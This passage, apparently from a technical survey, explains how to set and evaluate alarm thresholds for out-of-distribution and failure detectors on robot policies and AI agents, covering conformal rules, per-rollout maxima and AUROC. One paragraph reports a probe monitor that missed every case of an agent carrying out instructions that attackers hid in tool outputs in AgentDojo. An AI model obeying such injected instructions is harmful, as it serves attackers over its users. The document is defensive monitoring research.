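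The choice of labels should therefore determine which rollouts the evaluator keeps. An evaluator who labels by failure should keep only successful rollouts, while one who labels by shift should keep every rollout recorded under training conditions, including crashes, and accept a higher threshold. If the filter doesn't match the labels, the false-alarm rate will differ from the one the evaluator intended.

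It is harder to decide whether to include successful rollouts that contain bad behaviour. A robot may drop the box, fumble for it and close it in the end. If such rollouts stay in the reference set, the detector will treat fumbling as normal, but if they are removed, the next fumbled success will probably raise an alarm. The right choice depends on whether the operator wants to be alerted to fumbling. The evaluator should write the rule down and apply it to the videos before looking at any scores. Otherwise the evaluator can easily find something wrong with whichever rollouts scored highest, and removing those lowers the threshold.

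### What the reference set leaves out

A small reference set will miss some normal situations. If a situation occurs in one rollout in twenty, the chance that it is absent from 20 rollouts is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. For a situation that occurs in one rollout in a hundred, the chance is 82%. It takes 59 rollouts to have a 95% chance of including the one-in-twenty situation at least once. (How many rollouts the percentile itself needs is a separate calculation.)

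The consequences of a gap depend on which set has it. If a gust of wind is missing from the fitting rollouts but present in the threshold rollouts, gusts get high scores, which help raise the threshold. If it is missing from both, every gust may set off an alarm. Even a situation that the threshold set includes can account for most of the false alarms. A 95th-percentile threshold allows alarms on 5% of clean steps, but those alarms may not be spread evenly across situations. If the lander spends 4% of its time touching down and touchdown is hard to predict, four-fifths of the alarms could come at touchdown, flight after flight, while the overall rate stays at the expected 5%.

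Agia and colleagues tested detectors that measure how far a robot's observations lie from those in the calibration rollouts. In the box-closing task, one detector that used the policy's internal features raised no alarm on 98% of successful rollouts with familiar boxes. When they changed the boxes' size and proportions beyond anything in the demonstrations, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but the detector raised an alarm on every one of those successes. If the labels mark distribution shift, all of those alarms were correct. But the detector would be useless to an operator whose boxes come in many sizes, unless the reference set included those sizes from the start. STAC, whose score depends on the policy's plans and not on how the scene looks, raised no alarm on 93% of the same successes.

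Using one threshold for several tasks can also hide poor detection on some of them. Suppose a robot spends half its time stacking cups and half wiping a table, and stacking produces much higher scores. A single threshold could raise alarms on 10% of stacking steps and no wiping steps. The average would be 5%, as planned, but a fault during wiping would trigger an alarm only if it pushed the score up to stacking levels. When the current task is known, a separate threshold for each task avoids this. Mittag and colleagues calibrated every policy in every environment separately.

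The agent's actions should also be as random in the reference set as in deployment. In evaluation, Mittag and colleagues replaced 5% of the actions with random ones for policies that choose from a short list of actions, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the actions of the other policies. At 5%, a 500-step lander flight includes about 25 random actions. If the reference set lacked these but the deployed lander still took them, it would visit slightly stranger states than the threshold allows for, and false alarms would rise. Collecting with noise and deploying without it makes the detector less sensitive than it could be.

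A reference set describes one policy on one machine, so it becomes outdated as either changes. Retraining the policy immediately changes any score computed from its internal features, even if the robot's behaviour looks the same. Motor wear and camera replacements change the data more slowly. The simplest check is to record a new batch of ordinary rollouts periodically and count the alarms at the old threshold. If the alarm rate is well above the nominal rate, something has changed. The operator should find the cause before collecting a new reference set, because otherwise data from a slowly failing gearbox would count as normal.

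### Adding perturbed rollouts on purpose

An evaluator can try to fill gaps in the reference set before they show up. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. It started from an existing failure detector called SAFE, a small network that uses the policy's internal features to score, at each step, how likely the rollout is to fail. SAFE is trained on labelled successes and failures, so it is not a pure out-of-distribution detector, but its method of setting a threshold from successful rollouts also applies to pure ones.

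The threshold at step $t$ is $\delta_t = \mu_t + q_\alpha$, where $\mu_t$ is a typical score at that step and $q_\alpha$ is a margin large enough that only about a fraction $\alpha$ of successful calibration rollouts should ever exceed the threshold. Setting $\alpha = 0.05$ corresponds to a 95th percentile taken over whole rollouts.

Rajaprakash and colleagues then made perturbed rollouts, which they call contrast sets. In simulation, they put distractor objects on the table or reworded the instruction without changing the task, and ran the policy again. On a real robot arm, they also combined the two kinds of change. They compared using ordinary rollouts throughout with adding perturbed rollouts only when training the score, only when calibrating the threshold, or in both steps. The tests used conditions further from the originals and included 2,406 rollouts per policy in simulation.

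They measured F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right, and runs from 0 to 1. The table shows how F1 changed when they added perturbed rollouts only to the calibration set, for the policies π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA.

| Policy | Change at α = 0.02 | Change at α = 0.05 | Average change, α from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | −0.044 | −0.004 | +0.024 |
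| OpenVLA, simulated | −0.110 | −0.048 | +0.004 |
| π0, real robot | −0.040 | −0.025 | +0.040 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | −0.024 | −0.014 | +0.006 |

The averages in the paper's main comparison all improved, but they exclude the two lowest settings, where F1 fell for every policy. An operator who wants few false alarms would choose those settings. F1 probably fell there because some perturbed successes have high scores. These raise the top percentiles of the calibration set, so more failures score below them and go undetected.

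Adding the perturbed rollouts to the training of the score helped more. For π0 on the real robot, it raised the average F1 from 0.41 to 0.58, but labeling every rollout a failure would have scored 0.73, because most of them did fail. The paper reports its headline results as ROC-AUC, but includes only the part of the curve that the chosen values of $\alpha$ reach. An alarm that always goes off scores 0 on this measure and would score 0.5 on standard ROC-AUC, so the two are not comparable.

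When Rajaprakash and colleagues added further changes, such as coloured tabletops, dim lighting and instructions in the passive voice, the detector generally did worse than with distractors and rewordings alone. In the main exception, π0 in simulation, ROC-AUC rose but F1 did not. The scorer's training data could also come from a different source than the data used to set the threshold. A scorer trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on real perturbed rollouts reached an average F1 of 0.52 on the real robot, against 0.48 when training and calibration both used the smaller stock of real rollouts.

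To keep the training set varied, they rejected rollouts in which the arm followed nearly the same path as in one they had already accepted. This makes sense for fitting, but it would skew a set used to choose a threshold. A percentile threshold depends on how often each situation occurs, and rejecting near-duplicates would leave common situations underrepresented.

Including perturbed rollouts in the calibration pool also changes what counts as normal. For π0 in simulation, the pool held 45 ordinary successes and 53 perturbed ones, so more than half of it was perturbed. That is reasonable if clutter on the table is part of the job, but the evaluator can then no longer use clutter as an out-of-distribution test case, because the detector has been calibrated to treat it as normal. The false-alarm rate also becomes an average over a mixture whose proportions the evaluator picked, and it will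 drift if clutter is rarer or more common in use. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee when conditions shift.

Calibration required some successful trials. The published version of π0 never succeeded in early trials on the robot, so it first had to be fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations.

### Repeated half-splits when rollouts are scarce

Ninety clean rollouts per policy are easy to collect in a simulator but take a lot of work on a two-armed robot that someone has to reset by hand. With 40 rollouts left after fitting, an evaluator might use 20 to set the threshold and 20 to measure the false-alarm rate. The measured rate would then depend on how the rollouts were split.

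Repeated half-splits reduce that dependence. The evaluator shuffles the 40 rollouts, computes the threshold from one half, and counts false alarms in the other half and detections in the faulty rollouts. The evaluator repeats this a few hundred times and reports the median and range of each count. Across the repeats, each of the 40 rollouts helps set the threshold in some rounds and is checked for false alarms in the others.

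The range also helps expose odd rollouts. Suppose one of the 40 has an extreme score. It will be in the half used to set the threshold in about 50% of the rounds. If the threshold depends on the few highest scores, the results will cluster around two values instead of one, and the evaluator will know there is a recording to watch.

The rounds are not independent experiments, however, because they reuse the same 40 rollouts, and two random halves share ten of them on average. The range shows how much the result depends on the split, but it is not a confidence interval for results on new rollouts, let alone for another policy. The method also fails if the detector was trained on any of the 40 rollouts. In that case, the evaluator must refit the detector in every round or keep a separate fitting set.

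### What a few unnoticed faults do to the threshold

Even a carefully collected set may contain unnoticed faults, such as a brief sensor dropout. For example, a hypothetical calibration set of 1,000 steps might contain 970 clean steps and 30 faulty ones. The clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The faulty scores have a mean of about 6 and the same standard deviation, so nearly all of them are higher than the clean scores.

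The 95th percentile leaves 50 steps above it. The 30 faulty steps take up most of those places, which leaves 20 for clean steps. The share of clean steps above the threshold is 20 out of 970, or 2.1%, and the threshold moves from 1.64 to 2.04. In general, if a share $c$ of the set is faulty and outscores everything else, a threshold meant to give a false-alarm rate of $a$ gives

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

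as long as $c$ is smaller than $a$.

At the 99th percentile, $c$ is larger than $a$, so the formula no longer applies. Only ten steps lie above the threshold, all of them faulty, and the other 20 of the 30 faulty steps lie below it. The last column of the table shows the effect on a milder fault, with scores around 3, that the agent meets later.

| Threshold | Calibration set | Value | False-alarm rate | Detection rate, same fault | Detection rate, milder fault |
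|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | Clean | 1.64 | 5% | about 100% | 91% |
| 95th percentile | 3% faulty | 2.04 | 2.1% | about 100% | 83% |
| 99th percentile | Clean | 2.33 | 1% | about 100% | 75% |
| 99th percentile | 3% faulty | 6.43 | about 0% | 33% | about 0% |

The contamination does modest harm to detection when the threshold is set at the 95th percentile. At the 99th, which an evaluator might have picked to limit false alarms, it makes a good detector miss two-thirds of a glaring fault and nearly all of a milder one. That detector would still look excellent on clean test data, because it would almost never raise an alarm.

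Discarding the highest-scoring steps to clean the reference set can set the detection threshold too low. If an evaluator discarded the top 3% of a clean set of 1,000 steps, a threshold at the 95th percentile of the remaining 970 would give a false-alarm rate of about 7.9% instead of 5%. It is safer to use high scores only to choose which recordings to inspect, and to remove a step only when the logs or video show an actual fault.

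## Setting the threshold from a percentile of in-distribution scores

Suppose the calibration set holds 1,000 scores from clean steps. The evaluator sorts them from lowest to highest and takes the 950th, which is the 95th percentile, as the threshold. This leaves 50 scores above it. If scores from new clean steps follow the same distribution, about 5% of them will also exceed the threshold and raise an alarm.

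Early studies often chose the threshold by hand. In 2020, for example, Hoel and colleagues had a simulated driving agent fall back on a safe action when the networks in its ensemble disagreed by more than a fixed amount. An evaluator can't tell from a threshold like this how often the agent will fall back in ordinary traffic, and has to choose a new one for every new detector. With a percentile, the evaluator chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate and sets the threshold at the matching percentile of the in-distribution scores.

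This procedure leaves the detection rate open. If $F$ is the distribution of clean scores and $G$ the distribution of OOD scores, a threshold $h$ with $F(h) = 0.95$ gives

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = 1 - F(h) = 0.05, \qquad \text{detection rate} = 1 - G(h).$$

The calibration set contains no information about $G$. In the invented example below, clean scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and each fault shifts the whole distribution by a different amount. The threshold is the same in every row.

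| Effect of the fault on the scores | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers them by 1 | 5% | 0.4% |
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Raises them by 1 | 5% | 26% |
| Raises them by 2 | 5% | 64% |
| Raises them by 3 | 5% | 91% |

The case in the top row can happen in practice. For example, if a camera freezes, successive images are identical, so a detector that scores the change between images will give unusually low scores.

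Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports an extreme case with a language-model agent. The detector was a probe, a small model that predicts bad behaviour from the agent's internal activations. In AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the output of the agent's tools, one probe ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones well, with an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions at least once. (Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats the result as under-supported for that reason.)

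*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) proves a bound on the false alarms of its detector, FIPER. The bound applies only to successful rollouts, and the paper notes that a similar bound for failures would require failure data.

### From steps to whole rollouts

A percentile of step scores controls the false-alarm rate per step, but an operator usually bears the cost per rollout. If every alarm makes the lander abort, what matters is how many flights contain at least one. Gao works out how quickly the two rates diverge. With a false-alarm rate of $p$ at each of $n$ independent opportunities, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-p)^n$:

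| Opportunities per rollout or task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

An agent's successive scores are not independent, so the true probability of at least one alarm in a rollout could be lower or higher than independence implies. Without any assumption about dependence, it lies between $p$ and $\min(1, np)$. It equals $p$ if alarms cluster completely, so that a few rollouts have alarms at every opportunity and the rest have none. It reaches $np$ if no rollout has more than one alarm. With $p = 5\%$, the range is 5% to 50% for ten opportunities and 5% to 100% for a 500-step lander flight, which is too wide to be useful. Testing more steps doesn't narrow the range, because it only makes the estimate of $p$ more precise.

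The evaluator therefore has to choose the unit before setting the threshold. For a language-model agent, the unit could be a single request to the model, one attempt at a task, or all attempts at that task. Gao used ten attempts at a task as one unit, to represent a system that may retry. He warned that the resulting rates don't apply to a system that runs each task once.

Controlling the rate per rollout requires only a small change to the procedure. A rollout contains at least one alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold:

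$$S_t > h \text{ for some } t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_t S_t > h .$$

The evaluator records the maximum score of each calibration rollout and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of those maxima. This works however strongly the steps in a rollout depend on each other, because the maxima already reflect any clustering of high scores.

This raises the threshold. If a rollout has 20 independent steps with normally distributed scores, the per-step threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and the per-rollout threshold is 2.80. If a fault raises every score by 3 standard deviations, 91% of faulty steps exceed the lower threshold and 58% exceed the higher one. If the fault lasts five steps and the scores are independent, at least one step exceeds the higher threshold 99% of the time. Detection is less likely when the scores are positively correlated, because a low score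 on one faulty step makes a low score on the next more likely.

A rollout's maximum score also depends on its length, because a longer rollout has more chances to produce a high score. If an evaluator stops calibration flights after 200 steps and then lets the lander fly for 500, the threshold will be too low.

A threshold based on maxima would normally produce far fewer alarms per step than a per-step threshold. Mittag and colleagues based the threshold for the accumulating version of DEXTER on maxima, but it still raised alarms on 4.2% of clean steps, compared with about 5% for the detectors with per-step thresholds. This is probably because a cumulative sum falls slowly, so a single false alarm can last for many steps. Such a detector can therefore have similar false-alarm rates per step and per rollout, while the two rates can be very different for a detector with brief, scattered alarms.

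### How to choose the percentile when rollouts are few

The exact rank chosen for the threshold matters more when there are few scores. With one maximum score from each of 20 rollouts, moving the threshold from the 19th-lowest score to the highest halves the expected false-alarm rate, while moving it from the 950th to the 951st of 1,000 scores hardly changes the rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting limits from past data, gives a rule for choosing the rank.

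Suppose there are $n$ calibration maxima, and a new clean rollout adds one more. The rule assumes that all $n+1$ are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. If there are no ties, the new maximum is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It exceeds the $k$-th smallest calibration maximum only if its rank is $k+1$ or higher, which has probability

$$\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}.$$

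To keep this at or below $\alpha$, $k$ must be at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. The lowest threshold that meets the condition is therefore the calibration maximum in place

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is $20 \times 0.95 = 19$, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. The new rollout exceeds it only if it has the highest score of all 20, which has a probability of one in 20.

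In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) take the peak score from each successful calibration rollout and set the threshold from a percentile of these peaks. Their robots perform tasks such as picking up a needle or retracting tissue.

The next table compares the rule with the plain 95th percentile, defined as the lowest score with at least 95% of the set at or below it.

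| Calibration rollouts | Place of plain 95th percentile | Expected false-alarm rate | Place under the conformal rule | Expected false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 9.1% | none | – |
| 19 | 19th | 5.0% | 19th | 5.0% |
| 20 | 19th | 9.5% | 20th | 4.8% |
| 50 | 48th | 5.9% | 49th | 3.9% |
| 100 | 95th | 5.9% | 96th | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 950th | 5.1% | 951st | 5.0% |

With fewer than 19 rollouts, $k$ is larger than $n$, and no finite threshold keeps the expected rate at 5%. Huang and colleagues therefore require $\alpha$ to be at least $1/(n+1)$. A target of 1% needs at least 99 rollouts.

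Robot studies often have too few calibration rollouts for the false-alarm rates they target. Römer and colleagues calibrated each of their two real-robot tasks on 10 rollouts and averaged the results over target rates from 1% to 10%. For a constant threshold, 10 rollouts are enough for the 10% target but none of the lower ones. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, aimed at 5% on real robots but computed the final percentile from only 12 to 18 rollouts in five of eight configurations. With 12 rollouts, even a threshold set at the largest value has an expected false-alarm rate of 7.7%. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, use the plain percentile, so they describe their false-alarm level as approximate.

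Exchangeability requires no particular score distribution, and it allows some dependence between rollouts. It fails if the policy, the robot or the working conditions differ between calibration and use. Applying the formula to steps instead of rollouts also breaks it. Twenty flights of 500 steps contain 10,000 scores, but setting $n$ to 10,000 would be a mistake, because steps within a flight resemble each other more than they resemble steps from other flights.

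The bound also applies to each alarm separately. Huang and colleagues monitor a fixed camera and a wrist camera with separate thresholds, each with a false-alarm bound of $\alpha$. If the operator responds to either alarm, the false-alarm rate could be as high as $2\alpha$. FIPER also has two scores but raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds. The combined alarm can't go off more often than either score's own alarm would, so a bound of $\alpha$ on one score's alarm also covers the combined alarm.

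### Average rates and certified rates

The 5% false-alarm rate expected with 19 rollouts is an average over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have collected, but the evaluator has only one. If its 19 maxima all happen to be low, the threshold will be low too, and the false-alarm rate will stay above 5% for as long as that threshold is used.

The spread is easy to calculate if the rollouts are independent. Let $q$ be the true share of clean rollouts whose maximum exceeds the largest of the 19. For $q$ to be greater than some value $u$, all 19 calibration maxima must have missed the top share $u$ of the distribution, so

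$$\Pr(q > u) = (1-u)^{19}.$$

This is the Beta(1, 19) distribution, which has a mean of 5%. The chance that the true rate is above 5% is $0.95^{19}$, or 38%, and the chance that it is above 10% is 14%. Setting $(1-u)^{19}$ to 0.05 gives $u = 14.6\%$, so the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 14.6%.

If an operator collects 19 fresh rollouts every week and sets a new threshold from them, the weekly false-alarm rates should average about 5% over a year. But the rate would exceed 5% in about 20 of the 52 weeks, and 14.6% in two or three.

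An operator who keeps one threshold for years may want a stronger guarantee. Gao's rule uses the largest of $m$ maxima only if the rate beyond it is at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$. That requires $(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta$, or

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)} .$$

For a 5% rate and 95% confidence, $m$ is 59. The threshold is high enough exactly when at least one calibration maximum falls in the top 5%, so this is also the number of rollouts needed for a 95% chance of including a one-in-twenty situation.

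Gao's rule also allows thresholds below the largest maximum. The rate of exceeding the $r$-th largest of $m$ maxima follows a Beta($r$, $m-r+1$) distribution, and the evaluator picks the largest $r$ for which the 95% upper limit on this rate stays within the target. Setting the threshold at the second-largest maximum requires 93 rollouts.

The extra confidence reduces the number of detections. With 59 rollouts, the rate beyond the largest maximum averages only 1.7%, so the threshold is usually higher than a true 5% threshold. The gap is smaller with 1,000 rollouts, where the evaluator could use about the 39th largest maximum, which has an average rate of 3.9%.

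Gao applied the rule to a test of web agents, ST-WebAgentBench, which had 23 independent units without unsafe behaviour for calibration. Even with the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores, the false-alarm rate can only be bounded below 12.2% with 95% confidence, so the data could not certify a 10% rate. Gao's procedure then sets no threshold. A detector without a threshold raises no false alarms, but Gao does not count this as a success. The same 23 units would have been enough for the conformal rule to set a threshold for an average rate of 5%. A study that reports a "guaranteed" false-alarm rate should therefore state whether the guarantee applies to the average rate or bounds the rate with a given confidence.

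Certification also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability. A robot's rollouts from one afternoon may be exchangeable with its next rollout that afternoon, which is enough for the average guarantee. But they share the same lighting and motor temperature, so 59 of them aren't 59 independent samples of the conditions the robot will meet over a year.

### Tied scores

The conformal rule assumes that only scores strictly above the threshold raise an alarm, whereas Mittag and colleagues also raise one when the score equals the threshold. The difference hardly matters for continuous scores because ties are so rare. It can matter for scores that take only a few values, such as the number of ensemble networks that reject a transition, because ties are more likely.

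Suppose 12 of 19 clean rollouts have a maximum score of 3 and the others have lower maxima, so the threshold is 3. If a score of 3 triggers an alarm, roughly 63% of clean rollouts will raise one. Requiring a score above 3 keeps the expected rate at or below the intended 5%. Both the conformal rule and Gao's bound remain valid with ties as long as alarms require a score strictly above the threshold, although the true rate may then be well below the target.

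Requiring a score to be strictly above the threshold can also prevent the alarm from ever firing. If a detector reports probabilities rounded to two decimals and one clean rollout reaches 1.00, a threshold set at the largest of the 19 rollout maxima is 1.00, and no score can exceed it. Recording the score before rounding usually solves this.

The choice between "above" and "at or above" affects only test scores that exactly equal the threshold, so it helps to count them. Gao first used "at or above" on AgentDojo and switched to "above" after the test. No test score equalled a threshold, so every decision stayed the same.

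### Thresholds that change during a rollout

A constant threshold works best if clean scores stay at a similar level throughout a rollout, but they often don't. Suppose the lander's clean scores are about 1 during descent and about 4 at touchdown. Touchdowns alone would then determine the 95th percentile of the maxima, which might be 5. A fault during descent could raise the score from 1 to 4 without causing an alarm.

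One way to avoid this is to set a separate percentile at each step, for example by comparing step 50 of a new flight only with step 50 of the calibration flights. This catches the fault during descent. But every step then has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate per rollout has no useful bound. Römer and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover such thresholds.

A conformal band varies over time and still controls the rate per rollout. The evaluator divides the calibration rollouts into two groups. The rollouts in one group provide the mean clean score $\mu(t)$ at each step and a scale $s(t)$. For each rollout $i$ in the other group, the evaluator computes the largest scaled excess over the mean,

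$$R_i = \max_t \frac{S_i(t) - \mu(t)}{s(t)},$$

takes a high percentile $c$ of these values, and sets the threshold at each step to

$$h_t = \mu(t) + c\,s(t).$$

A new rollout crosses this line at some step exactly when its own $R$ exceeds $c$. The argument for maxima and the conformal rule for choosing the percentile therefore still apply, with $R_i$ in place of the raw maximum. The sample size in that rule is the number of rollouts in the second group, so a band needs more rollouts than a constant threshold.

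Xu and colleagues' detector, FAIL-Detect, uses two kinds of scale. A constant $s(t)$ puts the threshold at the same height above the mean at every step. The other widens the band at steps where clean rollouts vary a lot. (The formula in the paper's appendix subtracts the score from the mean, which would measure dips. An upper threshold needs the mean subtracted from the score, as shown here.) Römer and colleagues use the absolute deviation, which keeps the bound valid but can make the band wider than necessary, because unusually low clean scores also increase $c$.

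#### Evidence on which threshold works best

FIPER directly compares all three approaches. One of its two scores measures how unfamiliar the policy's internal features are, using the error of a network trained on clean rollouts. The other, action-chunk entropy (ACE), measures the spread of many plans sampled from the policy. The table shows results for the combined alarm, averaged over five robot tasks and over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%. The time to alarm is a share of the longest allowed episode and includes only the failures that FIPER caught.

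| Threshold | False-alarm rate on successful rollouts | Failures detected | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from maxima | 13% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Conformal band | 16% | 72% | 0.47 |
| Separate limit at each step | 35% | 91% | 0.30 |

The band detected 13 percentage points more failures than the constant threshold, with 3 points more false alarms, which looks like a real improvement. The separate limits are harder to judge. They caught more failures sooner, but they also raised alarms on more than twice as many successful rollouts, and lowering any threshold tends to have both effects. When Römer and colleagues let either score trigger the alarm on its own, the separate limits flagged every failure and 95% of the successes.

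For their main results, Römer and colleagues chose, for each method, the threshold type and averaging window that performed best across all the test tasks. This makes the comparison between methods fairly even, but all the results are probably somewhat better than a new user would get. For FIPER, they chose the separate limits, which give earlier warnings but lose the proven bound on false alarms.

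The follow-up by Mittag and colleagues gives cleaner evidence because its detector had the same target false-alarm rate with and without step-by-step scaling of the scores. With scaling, the first alarm came 16.4 steps earlier (95% interval 12.6 to 20.6), but AUROC hardly rose. Their AUROC compares faulty and clean scores from the same step, so most of any shared drift cancels out even without scaling. The alarm, however, depends on a single threshold for all steps, which has to be high enough for the late scores if clean scores rise late in the episode.

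FAIL-Detect is weaker evidence for time-varying bands because its main comparison can't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the score. Xu and colleagues compared scores that use a time-varying band with STAC, which uses a constant threshold. STAC usually detected failures only after the average successful rollout would have ended, but it also adds up its score over the rollout, which slows detection by itself.

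Time-varying thresholds depend on successful rollouts following a similar schedule. If a robot misses an object and grasps it on the second attempt, the grasp and everything after it happen late. The high scores that normally accompany the grasp then occur at steps where the threshold is low, so a successful rollout raises an alarm. Römer and colleagues suggest a constant threshold for tasks that the policy can complete in different orders or at different speeds. A time-varying threshold also needs enough calibration rollouts at every step. If most clean rollouts end by step 60, the threshold at step 100 is computed from a few slow ones or from padding.

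Rolland and colleagues measured how much performance a detector loses when its band is set without failure data. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if alarms and failures match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. With the best threshold, chosen in hindsight, their stronger detector scored 0.75 on one dataset and 0.72 on the other. With a band calibrated on human demonstrations, it scored 0.68 and 0.64, so the loss is modest for a detector that separates failures well.

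### Why the false-alarm rate misses its target

The target false-alarm rates in the FIPER comparison averaged 5.5%, but the actual rate was 13% with the constant threshold and 16% with the band. Römer and colleagues explain that the bound holds only for successful rollouts in familiar conditions, while their tests also included altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size. About 450 of the roughly 720 successful test rollouts came from altered conditions, judging by the success rates they report. Under failure labels, an alarm on one of these rollouts counts as false, even though the calibration set contained no rollouts from altered conditions.

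FIPER also suggests that a larger calibration set might help, as might separating it from the rollouts used to train the detector. FIPER used the same rollouts for both, which tends to make thresholds too low. This reuse probably explains little of the excess in the combined alarm, because ACE has no network to train, so the reuse should hardly affect its threshold, and the combined alarm can't go off more often than the ACE alarm. The altered conditions and the small number of rollouts on the real robots are more convincing explanations.

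Xu and colleagues' results support that explanation. In simulation, bands calibrated in familiar conditions still worked after the camera was bumped by 10 cm. On real robots with a crumpled or differently coloured towel, the same kind of band sometimes flagged nearly every successful rollout. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Calibrating on successes from the new conditions improved the results for most detectors, but it requires successful rollouts from each new setting, and the detector then treats that setting as familiar.

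A threshold can also miss its target false-alarm rate even when nobody deliberately changes the conditions. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds set for a 10% rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% for the two main monitors. Gao treats this as a mismatch between the calibration and test cases, which a larger calibration set would not necessarily correct.

To find the cause of excess false alarms, the evaluator can count false alarms on held-out rollouts recorded under the calibration conditions. If that rate is close to the target, the excess comes from the change in conditions. If it is also too high, the likely causes are too few calibration rollouts, a threshold set per step instead of per rollout, or calibration data that was also used to train the detector. Twenty held-out rollouts will reveal only large errors, since a true rate of 5% will often produce anywhere from zero to three false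 alarms.

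## Measuring whether the two sets of scores separate

A percentile threshold can meet its target false-alarm rate exactly and still miss every OOD situation. To check whether a score responds to unfamiliar situations, the evaluator plots histograms of the scores from clean test rollouts and from steps labelled OOD on the same axis. If the OOD histogram lies far to the right, a wide range of thresholds will work, but if the two histograms coincide, none will. Most detectors fall in between, and the statistics researchers use to summarise the separation don't always agree.

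### From two histograms to one curve

The evaluator can start with the threshold at the 99th percentile of the clean scores and lower it gradually. Each position gives two shares: the clean steps above the threshold (the false-alarm rate) and the OOD steps above it (the detection rate). Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. With $F$ and $G$ again standing for the distributions of clean and OOD scores, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ is $F^{-1}(1-\alpha)$, and the curve is

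$$\text{ROC}(\alpha) = 1 - G\bigl(F^{-1}(1-\alpha)\bigr).$$

For the invented fault that raised normally distributed scores by 2 standard deviations, the detection rate is 64% at 5% false alarms, 76% at 10% and 88% at 20%. Choosing a percentile threshold from the clean scores sets the false-alarm rate, which is the horizontal position on this curve. Measuring the detection rate at that position requires OOD scores.

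Suppose the same percentage of OOD steps and clean steps exceed each threshold, such as 5% of both at one threshold and 10% of both at a lower one. The curve is then the diagonal, and the detector does no better at any threshold than one that raises alarms at random. The percentages have to match at every threshold, because a curve can touch the diagonal at one point and lie well away from it elsewhere.

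### AUROC as a count of pairs

AUROC is the area under this curve. It is also the probability that a random OOD score exceeds a random ID score, so you can calculate it by counting pairs. Suppose five ID steps score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three OOD steps score 3.5, 4.5 and 6. The 3.5 exceeds three ID scores, the 4.5 exceeds four and the 6 exceeds all five, so the OOD score is higher in 12 of the 15 pairs and the AUROC is 0.80. A tie counts as half, so if the 3.5 were a 3, the total would be 11.5 and the AUROC 0.77.

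We can also get the AUROC of 0.80 from percentiles. Two of the five clean scores exceed the OOD score of 3.5, one exceeds 4.5 and none exceeds 6. Those shares (0.4, 0.2 and 0) average 0.2, and AUROC is one minus that average. An OOD step therefore sits on average at the 80th percentile of the clean scores, well below an alarm set at the 95th, even though an AUROC of 0.80 sounds respectable.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring the eight scores above, or taking their logarithms, leaves all 15 comparisons unchanged. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses this property to show that several detectors with different formulas are equivalent by AUROC and FPR95. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the best possible ROC curve comes from the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which measures how much more probable an input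 is under OOD conditions than under familiar ones. A detector built from clean data alone can't compute this ratio because it lacks the numerator. The numerator also depends on the fault, so the best score for one fault may be a poor one for another.

With an agent, the evaluator must also choose which pairs to count. Gao notes that AUROC weights each unit by the number of rows it contributes. If the evaluator pools all steps, a faulty lander that hovers for 300 steps after onset counts ten times as much as one that crashes after 30. Mittag and colleagues instead computed AUROC for each flight in the lander benchmark and averaged the results, which gives every flight equal weight. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies a robot policy that takes images and instructions, recommends resampling whole episodes to estimate an error range,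 because neighbouring steps come from the same rollout.

### AUPRC and how common the OOD steps are

An operator who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. The share of alarms that are correct is the precision. If a share $\pi$ of all steps is OOD (here $\pi$ stands for a proportion and not for the policy), the false-alarm rate is $\alpha$ and the detection rate is $D$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

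Suppose a detector flags 62% of OOD steps and 5% of in-distribution steps. If half the steps are OOD, 93% of its alarms are real, but at the same threshold that share falls to 11% if one step in a hundred is OOD.

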